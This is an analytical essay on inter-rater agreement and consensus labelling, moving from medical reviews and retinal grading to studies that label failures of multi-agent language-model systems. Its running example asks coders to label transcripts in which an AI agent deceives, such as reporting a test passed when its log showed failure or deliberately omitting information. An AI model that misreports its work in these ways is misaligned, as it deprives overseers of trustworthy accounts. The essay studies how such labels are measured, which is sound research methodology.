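Armijo-Olivo and colleagues compared published Cochrane ratings with those of blinded external reviewers and also found low agreement, with a kappa of 0.02 for overall risk and a median of 0.19 for the separate domains. *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool* cites these figures to show that its own tool compares favourably with others. It also warns that its two reviewers belonged to the same team and may have agreed more often than reviewers from different teams would.

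*Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, by Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, compared the agreed ratings that different systematic reviews had already given the same studies. The reviews had all used ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies. Their ratings of the same study varied considerably. These ratings are more realistic than Hartling's because the reviewers were doing their ordinary work rather than taking part in a test. But the reviews may have asked different questions about the same study, so some differences in rating could be legitimate.

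Kanukula (2024) had pairs of reviewers judge 42 meta-analyses of nutrition research for bias from missing evidence. Raw agreement between pairs was high for most items, but chance-corrected agreement varied substantially. When pairs disagreed, most often one chose "some concerns" and the other chose "high risk". In 35 of the 42 meta-analyses, neither pair judged the risk to be low. The pairs usually agreed that there was a problem but differed over how serious it was, which matters if a review excludes only high-risk results.

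*Effect of standardized training*, the plan for a trial of reviewer training, describes an earlier comparison of the research team's ratings with those of Cochrane reviewers. The kappas were considerably higher than in previous studies, and the team suspects this was because it wrote specific decision rules in advance and trained its raters intensively. Hartling's reviewers also had decision rules, so the amount of training may matter more than the existence of rules. The range of topics may also matter, because Hartling's trials covered many areas of medicine and reviewers had to consider different details for each one.

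Another part of Hartling's project gives some support for using specific rules. Reviewers used a different tool, the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, to rate 131 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Their agreement was poor or fair on most items but substantial on whether follow-up had lasted long enough, where clinical experts had set a minimum length for each review question beforehand. The reviewers rated the studies independently, so this agreement did not depend on discussing each one.

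### What specialists found when they discussed retinal images

To test accuracy, researchers need a standard that does not depend on the discussion. Hartling and colleagues had no such standard for risk of bias, so they checked whether trials with different ratings reported different treatment effects. They found no significant differences, but think their sample was probably too small to detect them. Only one of the 154 trials was rated as having a low overall risk of bias.

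Medical images offer better evidence, because people can re-examine the same picture. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause vision loss. Doctors grade photographs of the eye on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately, then discussed those they had graded differently until all three agreed. The researchers call this adjudication, although the original graders did it themselves.

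For 1,700 of the 1,813 usable photographs, the grade agreed in discussion matched the majority vote of the three independent grades. For the other 113, the agreed grade was higher than the majority vote for 97 and lower for 16.

The boundary between mild and moderate disease matters most, because moderate or worse disease is grounds for referral. By the agreed grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Of these, 185 (88.1%) had already been graded moderate or worse by majority vote, and 22 of the other 25 had been graded free of retinopathy. Each specialist alone had identified between 74% and 82% of the 210. Discussion also moved 10 photographs below the boundary, so the total at moderate or worse rose only from 195 to 210.

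These percentages cannot prove that the agreed grades were more accurate, because the study counts every difference from the agreed grades as an error by the individual grader or the vote. The same specialists produced both the independent grades and the agreed ones. If discussion had led them to see disease that wasn't there, the table would look the same.

The reasons for the differences are more persuasive. Three general ophthalmologists had also graded the photographs, and a retina specialist examined 193 cases in which their majority vote differed from the agreed grade. In 69 cases (36%), someone had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39 (20%), the grades differed over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. The agreed grade was lower in 33 of these. The retina specialists noticed that the same artefacts appeared in many photographs,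 which helped them recognise marks that were not part of the eye.

Anyone with the photograph can check such explanations, so they are stronger evidence than the specialists' seniority. However, only one specialist assigned the reasons, and there is no agreement figure for the counts.

Some grades changed largely because the specialists refined the definitions, rather than because they had overlooked details. They found the standard definitions unclear on some points, such as whether numerous haemorrhages near the centre of the retina made a case moderate or severe. Once they agreed on more precise definitions, many of their disagreements disappeared. An earlier grade might therefore count as an error under a definition that did not exist when the specialist assigned it. Another three specialists might have refined the definitions differently. Krause and colleagues recommend comparing separate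 adjudication groups as a next step, which would apply the second-team test to their own standard.

### How the standard changed the measured results

The researchers used the grades to evaluate a machine-learning model that estimated the severity of disease from a photograph. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without the disease. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

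| Standard | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | Full 2017 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Agreed grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The same outputs from the earlier model scored slightly worse against the agreed grades than against the majority vote. The full model improved on the earlier one by 0.034 against the majority vote and by 0.044 against the agreed grades. If the agreed grades are the better standard, a study that used only the majority vote would have underestimated the improvement by about a quarter.

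One result suggests that agreed grades are more accurate than a majority vote. When the model had to detect mild or worse disease, sharper images hardly improved its score against the majority vote, but they raised its score against the agreed grades from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm could take up a single pixel or less in the original images and about seven in the sharper ones. If the specialists had reached their grades by persuasion alone, the extra detail probably would not have made those grades so much easier to predict.

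This evidence has limits too. For moderate or worse disease, sharper images improved the score by 0.026 when measured against the majority vote, but by 0.018 against the agreed grades. The researchers also chose the model's settings using other images graded by the same adjudication method, which may have favoured the agreed grades.

Individually, the three ophthalmologists found only 75% to 76% of the cases that the agreed grades classed as moderate or worse. Their majority vote found 84%, and the model found 97%. The model also produced more false alarms, because the researchers had set it to miss as few cases as possible. Its specificity, the share of images below the moderate boundary that it classified correctly, was 92%, compared with 98% to 99% for the individual ophthalmologists.

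Krause and colleagues conclude that adjudicating a small set of images, equal in number to 0.22% of the training images, substantially improved the model. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the full model also had more training data, sharper images and a different architecture. The researchers do not report a version that differed only in whether its settings came from adjudicated grades.

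The model's scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still use adjudicated labels to evaluate newer systems, including language-model judges. In the myeloma study by Moll and colleagues, any answer both oncologists gave became the standard without further review. The retina specialists also discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on. Neither procedure catches an error that all the original graders made. A reviewer could look for such errors by labeling a random sample of the unanimous items without seeing the original labels.

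### Radiology's problem with consensus reading

Radiologists have long produced resolved labels through consensus reading, in which several readers interpret an image together. *Simple steps for improving multiple-reader studies in radiology* examined 29 studies from 1995 that used more than one reader. In 16, the readers interpreted all the images independently. The other 13 used only consensus reading. Just seven of the 29 papers described how the readers differed.

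If the readers never record separate interpretations, nobody can work out later how often they disagreed or whether one of them usually prevailed. The agreed result also doesn't show how well a single radiologist would do. In the retinal study, a specialist working alone missed between 18% and 26% of the cases that the group eventually counted as moderate or worse, which nobody could have learned from a report containing only the agreed grades.

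This objection is strongest when each image will normally have one reader in practice. If a clinic has two radiologists read each image and settle their differences, as some breast-screening programmes do, the accuracy of the final decision is what matters to patients. Double reading can find more cancers, but it may also lead to more women being called back for further tests. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a study by Healy and colleagues, which investigated whether consensus or arbitration after independent reading could reduce these recalls and still find as many cancers.

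Screening researchers can eventually compare decisions with biopsies and later diagnoses, so they can test a consensus procedure without assuming the consensus is correct. They should still keep the independent readings to tell whether a change in accuracy came from the second reader or from the discussion.

### Why a coder changes a label

A coder may change a label to correct an oversight. Suppose coder A marks a transcript as deceptive because the agent reported that a test had passed when its log showed a failure. Coder B missed the log entry and changes the label once A points it out. Any careful coder who saw the entry would probably do the same. The missed microaneurysms were oversights of this kind.

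Sometimes both coders notice the same evidence but one applies the wrong rule. B may have read the agent's incomplete answer correctly but forgotten that the codebook counts deliberate omissions as deception. The retina specialists had a similar problem with macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. Some referred patients with certain deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, although the study's limit was one disc diameter. During adjudication they returned to the rule and reassessed every image in which referable oedema might be present. The correction was easy to justify and made the agreed labels match the study's definition, but it did not show that the definition was medically best.

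B may also give way without learning anything new. For example, A may be confident that the agent's vague summary is evasive, while B thinks it is merely brief but doubts his own judgement. If A has much more experience, it may be sensible for B to defer. But the label then reflects only A's judgement, although the study presents it as a joint decision.

Hartling and colleagues expect consensus ratings to be free of individual errors and bias only if reviewers decided jointly and did not defer to the more senior one. In Campbell and colleagues' interview study, the undergraduate conceded more than twice as often as the professor, but the study could not show whether this was due to rank or knowledge.

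An outside coder could help show whether such concessions improved the labels. Suppose B gave way to A on 15 transcripts, and coder C then labels them without seeing the earlier labels or hearing the argument. If C agrees with A on 13, B's original labels are unlikely to have been as good as A's, because coin tosses would produce 13 or more matches only about 0.4% of the time. If C agrees with A on eight, the concessions have little independent support. In either case, C's labels would not show why B gave way, since a person can defer to someone who happens to be right.

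### Keeping a record of the changes

To tell these cases apart, coders need to write down their reasons before they talk. For each transcript, A and B could note the passage they based the label on, the rule they applied and how confident they were. If their labels differ, the notes will show whether B missed the passage A used, applied a different rule, or chose a different label from the same passage and rule. Notes written after the discussion are less useful, because coders who have agreed on a label may remember their reasons as clearer than they were.

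After discussing a disagreement, coders should record who changed their label and what evidence or argument prompted the change. Each coder could also state privately which label they would choose if the decision were theirs alone, since a junior coder may not want to reopen an argument in front of a senior one. A coder who changed labels after seeing an overlooked log entry should still choose the revised label. One who reverts to the original was probably accommodating the other coder.

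*Beyond Majority Vote* gives examples of such a partial record. The researchers kept the explanations and final labels of adjudicators who assessed possible errors in medical text. In one case, a medical expert first found no error but changed that judgement after reading the comments. In another, the expert and a fact checker continued to disagree. The adjudicators did not know whether a human annotator or an automated judge had flagged the text, so they could not favour either source.

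Moll and colleagues had their haematologist sort disagreements into five categories. One covered errors or omissions that would not affect a clinical decision, and another different conclusions that would lead to different care. The categories help a reader judge how much a disagreement matters, but not how it was settled, because a doctor can make a serious mistake by overlooking a single test result.

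If coders create a new rule during discussion, they also need to recheck the items they already agreed on. For example, A and B might decide, halfway through the transcripts they disagreed on, that a vague summary counts as deception only when the agent had precise information. Some of their 170 matching labels may then be wrong under the new rule.

A record of how coders settled each disagreement can also affect the result. A and B settled 27 disagreements and left three open. Suppose they settled 20 of the 27 by pointing to missed evidence or an existing rule, and the other seven only because one coder gave way. Of those seven, four were labeled "deceived" and three "did not deceive". A and B agreed on the label "deceived" for 45 transcripts in total, but the seven concessions and three open cases could reasonably receive either label. The number of deceptive transcripts could therefore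 be anywhere from 41 to 51, or 20.5% to 25.5% of the sample.

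## Multi-agent failure types: agreement reached after rounds of discussion

A and B discussed transcripts they had already labelled. Coders can also discuss one batch, revise the codebook and then label a new batch separately. The coders haven't negotiated the new labels, but they have trained one another through the earlier discussion. A study of AI agents obtained a kappa of 0.88 this way.

### A list of ways that AI agents fail

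Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task and message each other. One agent might write a program while another tests it. Six experts read roughly 150 traces, which are full logs of what the agents said and did, and built a list of the ways these systems fail.

The published list has 14 failure types in three groups. Five are specification failures, such as repeating finished steps or not knowing when to stop. Six are failures of alignment between agents, such as one agent withholding information that another needs. Three are verification failures, such as a missing or incomplete check of the result. A trace can show several types or none, so a coder gives it a separate yes/no label for each type.

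Some of the types are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester agent runs one of three tests, sees it pass and approves a faulty program. One coder might call this incomplete verification and another incorrect verification, while a third might say the agents ended the task too early. To find and fix such problems, three coders separately labelled five new traces in each of three rounds, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. The paper reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 "in the final rounds".

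### What the 0.88 measures

The three coders labelled each batch before they discussed it, so the 0.88 measures their agreement on new traces. It is evidence that they had come to apply the definitions in the same way. The 0.96 is different because A and B reached it by settling disagreements over the same transcripts.

The agreement figure from after the discussions doesn't meet Krippendorff's conditions for reliability data, because the coders had talked about the task at length and could draw on more than the written definitions. It measures how well these three coders agreed after practising together.

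The study involved several sets of traces, which readers can easily mix up:

| Traces | Who worked on them | Agreement between human coders |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 | Six experts, to build the list | Not what the 0.88 measures |
| 15 | Three coders, in three rounds | 0.88 on average in the final rounds |
| Probably 4 | Three coders, on systems new to the study | 0.79 |
| 1,642 | An automated judge, to produce the large dataset | None, since no person assigned these labels |

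The researchers also released the human labels, which cover 19 traces from four rounds. The list of failure types had 18, 17, 17 and finally 14 types. If the first three rounds are the ones in which the coders developed the definitions, the 0.88 comes from final rounds that used 17 types, before the list was cut to the published 14. Removing or merging types may have made the list easier to apply, but the 0.88 is not evidence of that.

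The release gives a separate yes/no mark for each of the three coders on every failure type. These marks could be independent labels, but coders who revise their own labels after a discussion, as A and B did, leave the same kind of record. The file doesn't show when a coder made a mark. A first-round kappa well below 1 would suggest that the marks predate the discussion, while a kappa near 1 in every round would suggest that the coders had revised them.

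In one version of the introduction, Cemri and colleagues report the 0.88 for all 15 traces. But the phrase "in the final rounds" excludes the first round, where agreement may have been much lower. Anyone can calculate first-round agreement from the released marks, provided they treat each round separately, because the same code number can refer to different failure types in different rounds.

### Averaging over people, rounds and failure types

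Cohen's kappa compares two coders, so a single value for three coders has to combine the kappas of three pairs. An average of 0.88 could come from three pairs with kappas near 0.88, or from kappas of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.68, where two of the coders disagree with each other much more than either does with the third. Averaging over rounds can hide a similar difference, since 0.96 in one round and 0.80 in the next also average 0.88.

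The failure types present a less obvious problem. A researcher can calculate kappa for each type and average the results, or pool the labels for all types into one table. Pooling can make coders look reliable when they are not. Suppose two coders label 100 traces for two failure types. Each gives the first type to 90 traces at random and the second to 10 at random. For either type they match on about 82% of traces, which is exactly the chance level, so kappa is 0. In the pooled table, however, each coder says "yes" half the time. Chance agreement falls to 0.50, and

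κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

The coders knew only that the first failure is common and the second rare. This knowledge raises the pooled kappa, even though they could not tell which traces contained either failure. Calculating kappa separately for each type would expose the problem, but with so few traces the estimates would be very unstable.

### Five traces at a time

If the final rounds were the last two, each coder assigned 170 labels in them (ten traces with 17 types each). Labels from the same trace tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a coder who misunderstands what the agents were trying to do may mislabel several failure types at once. The standard error for kappa treats all 170 labels as independent, so it will usually be too small.

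Resampling whole traces gives a better interval. The researcher draws as many traces as the study had, at random and with replacement, and keeps all of each trace's labels. The researcher then calculates agreement for that draw and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the 200 labels in the deception table came from ten long traces with 20 yes/no questions each. A and B still match on 170 labels, or 85%. If we treat the labels as independent, the 95% interval is about 80% to 90%. Now suppose all 30 disagreements occurred in two confusing traces, 15 in each, and we resample whole traces, drawing ten at a time with replacement. About one draw in nine contains neither confusing trace and gives 100% agreement. In some draws, the two traces appear a total of four or five times, and agreement falls to 70% or 62.5%.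 The 95% interval from resampling is 62.5% to 100%.

Even this method needs more than five traces to work well. Five traces allow only 126 different combinations, and if all five happen to be easy, no draw will contain a hard one.

A sample this small also leaves out many kinds of failure. If a failure type occurs in 10% of traces, the probability that a round of five contains no example is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the probability that all 15 traces contain none is about a fifth. When a round has no examples, coders can agree perfectly that the failure is absent without having to recognise it.

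### Stopping once agreement is high

Many teams repeat calibration rounds until agreement reaches a level they consider acceptable. This is a sensible way to train coders, but the figure from the last round is likely to be too high, because the team would have continued if it had been lower.

Suppose A and B never improve. Their labels on any new transcripts follow the proportions in the deception table, where kappa is 0.57. They label 20 new transcripts per round and stop when kappa reaches 0.75. With so few transcripts, a round passes by luck with a probability of about 0.2. The probability that at least one of three rounds passes is

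1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 0.49

With five rounds it is 0.67. The passing rounds would have an average kappa of about 0.85, and readers of a paper that reported only the last round would have no reason to suspect that the discussions had achieved nothing.

This is an extreme case, since discussion normally does help. The plural "final rounds" also supports Cemri and colleagues. If each round had a 0.2 chance of passing by luck, two given rounds would both pass only 4% of the time. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.88, although it may have raised the figure if the coders stopped because they were agreeing well.

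Fixing this takes little extra work. Once a round passes, the team stops changing the codebook, labels one more batch separately and reports that result whatever it is. A and B would need perhaps another hundred transcripts, because chance could again strongly affect the result from a batch of 20.

### Rules that never reach the codebook

A larger final batch would not correct for shared habits. Suppose the three coders discuss the tester agent that ran one of three tests, and agree to use "incomplete verification" whenever an agent skips a test. They will then agree more often in the next round, even if nobody writes the rule down.

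Another research team using the list has only the published definitions and may reasonably choose "incorrect verification" for the same trace. If that team then compares its system with those in the original study, part of the difference in failure rates could come from how the traces were coded.

A newcomer's labels can help find such rules. Suppose A and B reach a kappa of 0.85 on new transcripts after calibration, but coder C, who has only the codebook, reaches 0.55 with each of them. C may need practice. But if C repeatedly differs from A and B in the same way, the codebook probably lacks a rule that A and B share. They can add the rule and test the revised codebook with a new coder, since C has now learned it.

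### The round on unseen systems

Cemri and colleagues held a further round on multi-agent systems that they had not used to build the list, and reported a kappa of 0.79. This is a better test than the earlier rounds because the experts had shaped the failure types around the first systems. The same types may be harder to recognise in the traces of a new system, where the agents have different roles and write different kinds of messages.

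The paper describes this round in its introduction and in section 3.4, but the two descriptions leave some doubt about whether the 0.79 measures agreement among people or between people and the study's automated judge. The released labels suggest agreement among people. Of the 19 traces that humans labelled, 15 belong to the three development rounds. That leaves four for a fourth round, in which three coders again have separate marks, now on the published list of 14 types. These counts fit the round described in the paper well enough to make agreement among people the most likely reading, although they don't prove it.

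On this reading, 0.79 is the better figure to quote for the published list. It comes from the right version of the codebook and from systems that did not shape it. But it is very imprecise, because four traces with 14 types give only 56 labels per coder. If chance agreement were 0.65, as in the deception table, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.98 for one pair of coders, and resampling by trace would probably widen it. The fall from 0.88 to 0.79 is therefore not evidence that the list works worse on new systems.

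The further round also doesn't rule out shared habits. The release has columns for three coders in every round, so the same people probably took part throughout. If they did, they would have carried any unwritten rules over to the new systems.

### How the 0.88 became attached to 150 traces

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on teams of AI agents, summarises the study in two sentences. The first introduces the dataset of more than 1,600 traces. The second describes an analysis of 150 traces guided by expert human annotators, followed by the kappa of 0.88 in brackets. A reader would naturally conclude that the experts had all labelled the 150 traces and agreed at that level.

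One version of the original introduction makes the mistake easy, because it goes straight from the 0.88 on 15 traces to the 14 failure types that came out of the "comprehensive analysis". The number of traces affects how much the figure can support. For a single failure type with chance agreement of 0.65, a kappa of 0.88 from 150 traces has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. With ten traces, the same formula gives about 0.36, which would put the upper limit well above kappa's maximum of 1.

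The three coders all worked from an existing list, so their agreement shows only that they could apply it consistently. The summary also suggests that the coefficient supports the list itself, but a list could omit an important kind of failure and still produce a kappa of 1. To find out whether other experts would arrive at similar types, a second team would have to read the 150 traces and build its own list, much as Hartling's pairs of reviewers rated separately. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list covers every possible failure.

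### Agreement before and after calibration on a second project

If a study publishes agreement from before and after calibration, readers can judge whether the discussion helped. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures in a study of why small language models make particular mistakes. In one case, the model wrote a comma although the user had forbidden commas. The researchers calculated how strongly each word of the prompt had pushed the model towards or away from the comma and displayed the result as a heatmap. They also drew more detailed graphs of how these influences passed through the model.

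Two of the authors then judged separately whether the heatmap explained the mistake, whether only the graph did, or whether neither did. They labelled a first set of cases, held a calibration discussion to align their definitions, and measured agreement again:

| Source of the cases | Matches before calibration | Matches after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 15 of 21 (71.4%) | Not reported |
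| MATH (mathematics problems) | 8 of 16 (50.0%) | Not reported |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 9 of 19 (47.4%) | 30 of 34 (88.2%) |

The 88.2% agreement that Tan and colleagues report after calibration covers only the programming cases, although they present it as a result for the whole study. It should therefore be compared with the starting figure of 47.4%.

They do not say whether the 34 cases were new, but they probably were. Of the study's 270 programming failures, 53 (19.6%) were clear enough to analyse, and 19 + 34 = 53. The coders seem to have practised on 19 cases and used the remaining 34 as a fresh test. If so, the 88.2% is agreement between labels assigned separately after shared training, like the 0.88 in the multi-agent study, and not negotiated agreement.

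The improvement is too large to be due to chance alone. The paper's 95% intervals are 27.3% to 68.3% before calibration and 73.4% to 95.3% after it. The second batch could have been easier than the first, but it would have to be much easier to produce such a gap. This is good evidence that calibration can increase agreement between two coders on items they have not discussed.

The evidence is weaker for the study's other set of labels. When the heatmap or graph explained a mistake, the coders also recorded whether the model had given too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both. On the programming cases, they agreed on 7 of 12 (58.3%) before calibration and 20 of 24 (83.3%) after it. The intervals around these two rates overlap considerably, so the rise could partly be luck.

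None of these percentages is corrected for chance. In most programming cases the heatmap alone was enough to explain the mistake, so two coders would often match just by choosing that answer. If both chose it three-quarters of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two answers, chance agreement would be 0.59, and 88.2% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.71.

The missing entries in the table also matter because Tan and colleagues say that all the results in their main text use labels from after calibration. One of those results is that neither the heatmap nor the graph explained a substantial share of the mathematics mistakes. The two coders had agreed on only half of the mathematics cases before calibration, and there is no later figure. Their improvement on programming makes it plausible that they also improved on mathematics, but it doesn't show by how much.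 The 21 instruction-following cases in the first round were all the usable ones from the smallest model, so the coders had no fresh cases from that model left. Agreement on the same 21 after discussion would have been negotiated agreement.

### Language models that deliberate

Researchers can run a similar process with language models as coders. Suppose four models label the 200 deception transcripts, read one another's reasons and relabel the transcripts until kappa reaches 0.75. Like calibration, this process has rounds and a threshold, but the final kappa is a form of negotiated agreement because the models are relabeling transcripts they have already discussed. The 0.75 therefore reflects the stopping rule more than the models' reliability.

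The threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. If A and B settled 13 of their 30 disagreements, about half in each direction, kappa would rise from 0.57 to 0.76, whether or not the 13 new labels were correct. A model that gives way whenever another argues confidently would help the group reach the threshold sooner. Discussion is also unlikely to uncover mistakes that models with similar training share from the start.

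Language models have one advantage over human coders here, because researchers can restart them with no record of a discussion. Researchers could let the four models discuss one batch of transcripts, add the resulting rules to the codebook, and then give new copies of the models only that codebook and new transcripts. Any agreement that depended on unwritten understandings from the discussion would disappear. The models could still share tendencies from their original training, so a person would also have to label some of the transcripts.

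Before the heatmap analysis, Tan and colleagues asked four language models to find the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) in each failed answer. The models worked independently, without deliberating. In 57.4% of the programming cases, at least two of the four chose exactly the same token, compared with the 7.1% expected by chance.

"At least two of four" is a lenient standard, however. Four models form six pairs, so the average agreement between two models could be anywhere from about 10% (57.4 / 6), if only one pair matched in each of those cases, to 57%, if all four models always matched. Finding the actual figure would require the four models' separate answers.

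## Which agent caused the failure: labels settled by consensus alone

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can identify both. It contains 184 traces of failed tasks, each labelled with one responsible agent, one decisive step and a short explanation. In Cemri and colleagues' study, three coders separately labelled the same traces, whereas the three experts who labelled Who&When divided its traces between them and relied on discussion to get the labels right.

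The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions for testing AI assistants. For 126 of the traces, a program assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these traces have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an agent called the Orchestrator directs others that browse the web or open files, and these traces have up to 130 steps.

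### Three rounds of labelling

In the first round, each expert labelled a third of the traces and flagged any label they were unsure of. Under their written guide, they had to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistaken step. The guide allowed "some subjectivity", but they had to choose even when no agent had made an obvious mistake. The experts flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels.

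In the second round, the three experts discussed the flagged labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than deciding by majority. In the third, each expert checked a colleague's labels against the guide, and the group discussed and relabelled any trace with a problem.

The work took 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per trace. Giving every trace three separate labels would have taken far longer, so dividing the work was understandable.

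Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for seeking consensus. They argue that it brings the labels closer to the true answer by combining several viewpoints, and they cite Clemen's 1989 review of research on combining forecasts. That research mainly concerns separately produced forecasts, whose errors can partly cancel when averaged. Most Who&When traces had only one separate judgement, so there was nothing to average. The third round could still catch an oversight, although a checker who sees a colleague's label may go along with it.

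### Why the design yields no reliability coefficient

A reliability coefficient requires at least two independent labels for the same items. Each trace had one reader in the first round, and the checker in the third round already knew that reader's answer.

The paper includes a chart of how often the experts disagreed when they voted on one another's flagged labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, put the average at about 20%. But this rate covers only traces whose labels the first reader had doubted.

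Suppose A and B had divided the 200 deception transcripts between them and flagged 40, then both labeled those 40 and differed on 8, a rate of 20%. The other 160 transcripts would have only one label each, so A and B might have differed on anywhere from 8 to 168 of the full set. In the original table they differed on 30. If the 8 were among those 30, they would have missed the other 22 disagreements under this design.

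Flagged traces are probably harder than the rest, so the overall rate may well be below 20%. Coders' confidence is weak evidence for that, though, because a coder who misremembers a rule can apply it without doubt. The number of labels that changed in the third round would have given a rough check on the confident labels, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

Later papers describe the labelling less precisely. Ma and colleagues write that several annotators independently reviewed the logs and then reconciled their differences, which suggests that each trace had several independent labels. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, lists the labels as "manual", a category that covers any human labelling.

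### A second look at 29 traces

Ma and colleagues reread the GAIA traces from Magentic-One, leaving out one whose question was ambiguous. They doubted the published label in 14 of the remaining 29, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents tried several strategies, and more than one attempt contained a plausible decisive error. In five, it was unclear which agent or step to blame. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

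One task began with a picture in a NASA archive from the first week of August 2015. In the first attempt, the web-browsing agent didn't scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed, and the published label is that step, number 32. In the second attempt, which used the archive's calendar, the Orchestrator told the browsing agent around step 53 to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. A third attempt used patterns in the web addresses, and a content filter ended the fourth. An expert could defend choosing step 32, but could also blame either agent for the confusion over the calendar.

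Another doubtful label looks more like a mistake. The experts chose step 4, where the reviewers saw nothing obviously wrong, although a content filter stopped the run at step 24. In five other traces, the published label is the step where a content filter intervened, so if the experts had been consistent, they would probably have chosen step 24 here.

The reviewers then compared how often two language models named the labelled step. The last row of this table is the average over all 29 traces:

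| Traces | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 with labels the reviewers accepted | 44% | 53% |
| 14 with labels the reviewers doubted | 24% | 7% |
| All 29 | 34% | 31% |

GPT-5 does better than GPT-4o on the accepted labels but slightly worse on the full set. There are too few traces to be sure of either ranking, but doubtful labels could clearly change which model appears better.

Bad labels may not explain the whole gap between the rows. The doubted traces often contain several long attempts, which makes them harder for any reader. Five of the accepted labels mark a content-filter error, which is easy to spot. The reviewers also knew the published labels and had compared them with the models' answers, which could have influenced which labels they doubted. They report no agreement figure for their own review. Their result of 14 of 29 also cannot represent all 184 labels, since most of the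 dataset consists of much shorter traces.

### A similar procedure with a coefficient

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, followed nearly the same three rounds to label 220 failed traces. Their experts also flagged uncertain labels, discussed them until all agreed, and checked one another's work. But the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha from the first-round labels, before any discussion, and got 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step.

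Chen and colleagues don't specify which version of alpha they used. If it treated the steps as unordered categories, chance agreement would be low because there are many steps to choose from, and 0.64 would mean that two experts named the same step in about two-thirds of traces. If it gave partial credit for nearby steps, exact matches could be rarer.

They write that they distributed the traces evenly among the three experts, as in Who&When, but alpha cannot be calculated if every trace has only one label. Perhaps the experts all labelled a shared portion, or each labelled every trace. The paper does not report how many traces had at least two independent labels, and the precision of the two alphas depends on that number.

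### What makes an error decisive

The experts on both projects were looking for a decisive error, but the two papers define it differently. Zhang and colleagues ask what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed trace τ and replace the mistake that agent i made at step t with a correct action, which produces a new run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

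Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

In words, correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the label.

This gives each failed trace one right answer only if it is clear what the other agents do after step t. In the paper's definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that adjustment also removes every later mistake, correcting the first mistake always leads to success, so that mistake is decisive even if it did no harm.

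If the agents instead carry on as they normally would, some failures have no decisive error. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong year at step 4, another writes faulty code at step 9, and either mistake alone would make the answer wrong. Correcting only one of them would not prevent the failure. Under their guide, the experts also have to pick the most serious mistake, so an expert who thought the faulty code was worse would choose step 9, although the definition gives priority to the earliest decisive error.

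Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 6, and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it at step 8. Chen and colleagues would label step 8, because the system could have recovered until then. Under Zhang's definition the label is step 6, because a correct fact there would have led to success. Experts on the two projects could therefore label this trace differently without making a mistake, and a shared rule would remove the disagreement.

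"Inevitable" is also hard to apply strictly to systems built on language models. Their outputs vary from run to run, so a lucky recovery may remain possible until almost the last step. In practice, an expert has to judge when recovery has become very unlikely, and two experts may choose different steps.

### Testing a label by intervention

Ma and colleagues propose an experiment instead of more argument. Researchers would change the step labelled decisive, let the agents continue from there, and see whether they now succeed. This test follows directly from Zhang's definition, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive any expert is.

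Their system first splits a trace into separate attempts. For each attempt, a language model proposes the faulty step and writes a corrected instruction or plan. The agents then resume from that step three times. The proposal counts as validated if at least two runs succeed. It counts as refuted if most runs fail and show little progress even though the agents followed the correction in at least two of them. In one refuted case, the model proposed that the browsing agent had failed to find a file. The corrected instruction was to open that file, which the agent had already done, and the task failed again.

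The published traces could not be restarted, so the researchers collected new failed runs of the Who&When tasks that Magentic-One had attempted. The experiment therefore didn't test the published labels themselves. On the new runs, they tested 171 proposals with these results:

| Result | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 27 | 16% |
| Partially validated (clear progress but too few successes) | 8 | 5% |
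| Refuted | 31 | 18% |
| Inconclusive | 105 | 61% |

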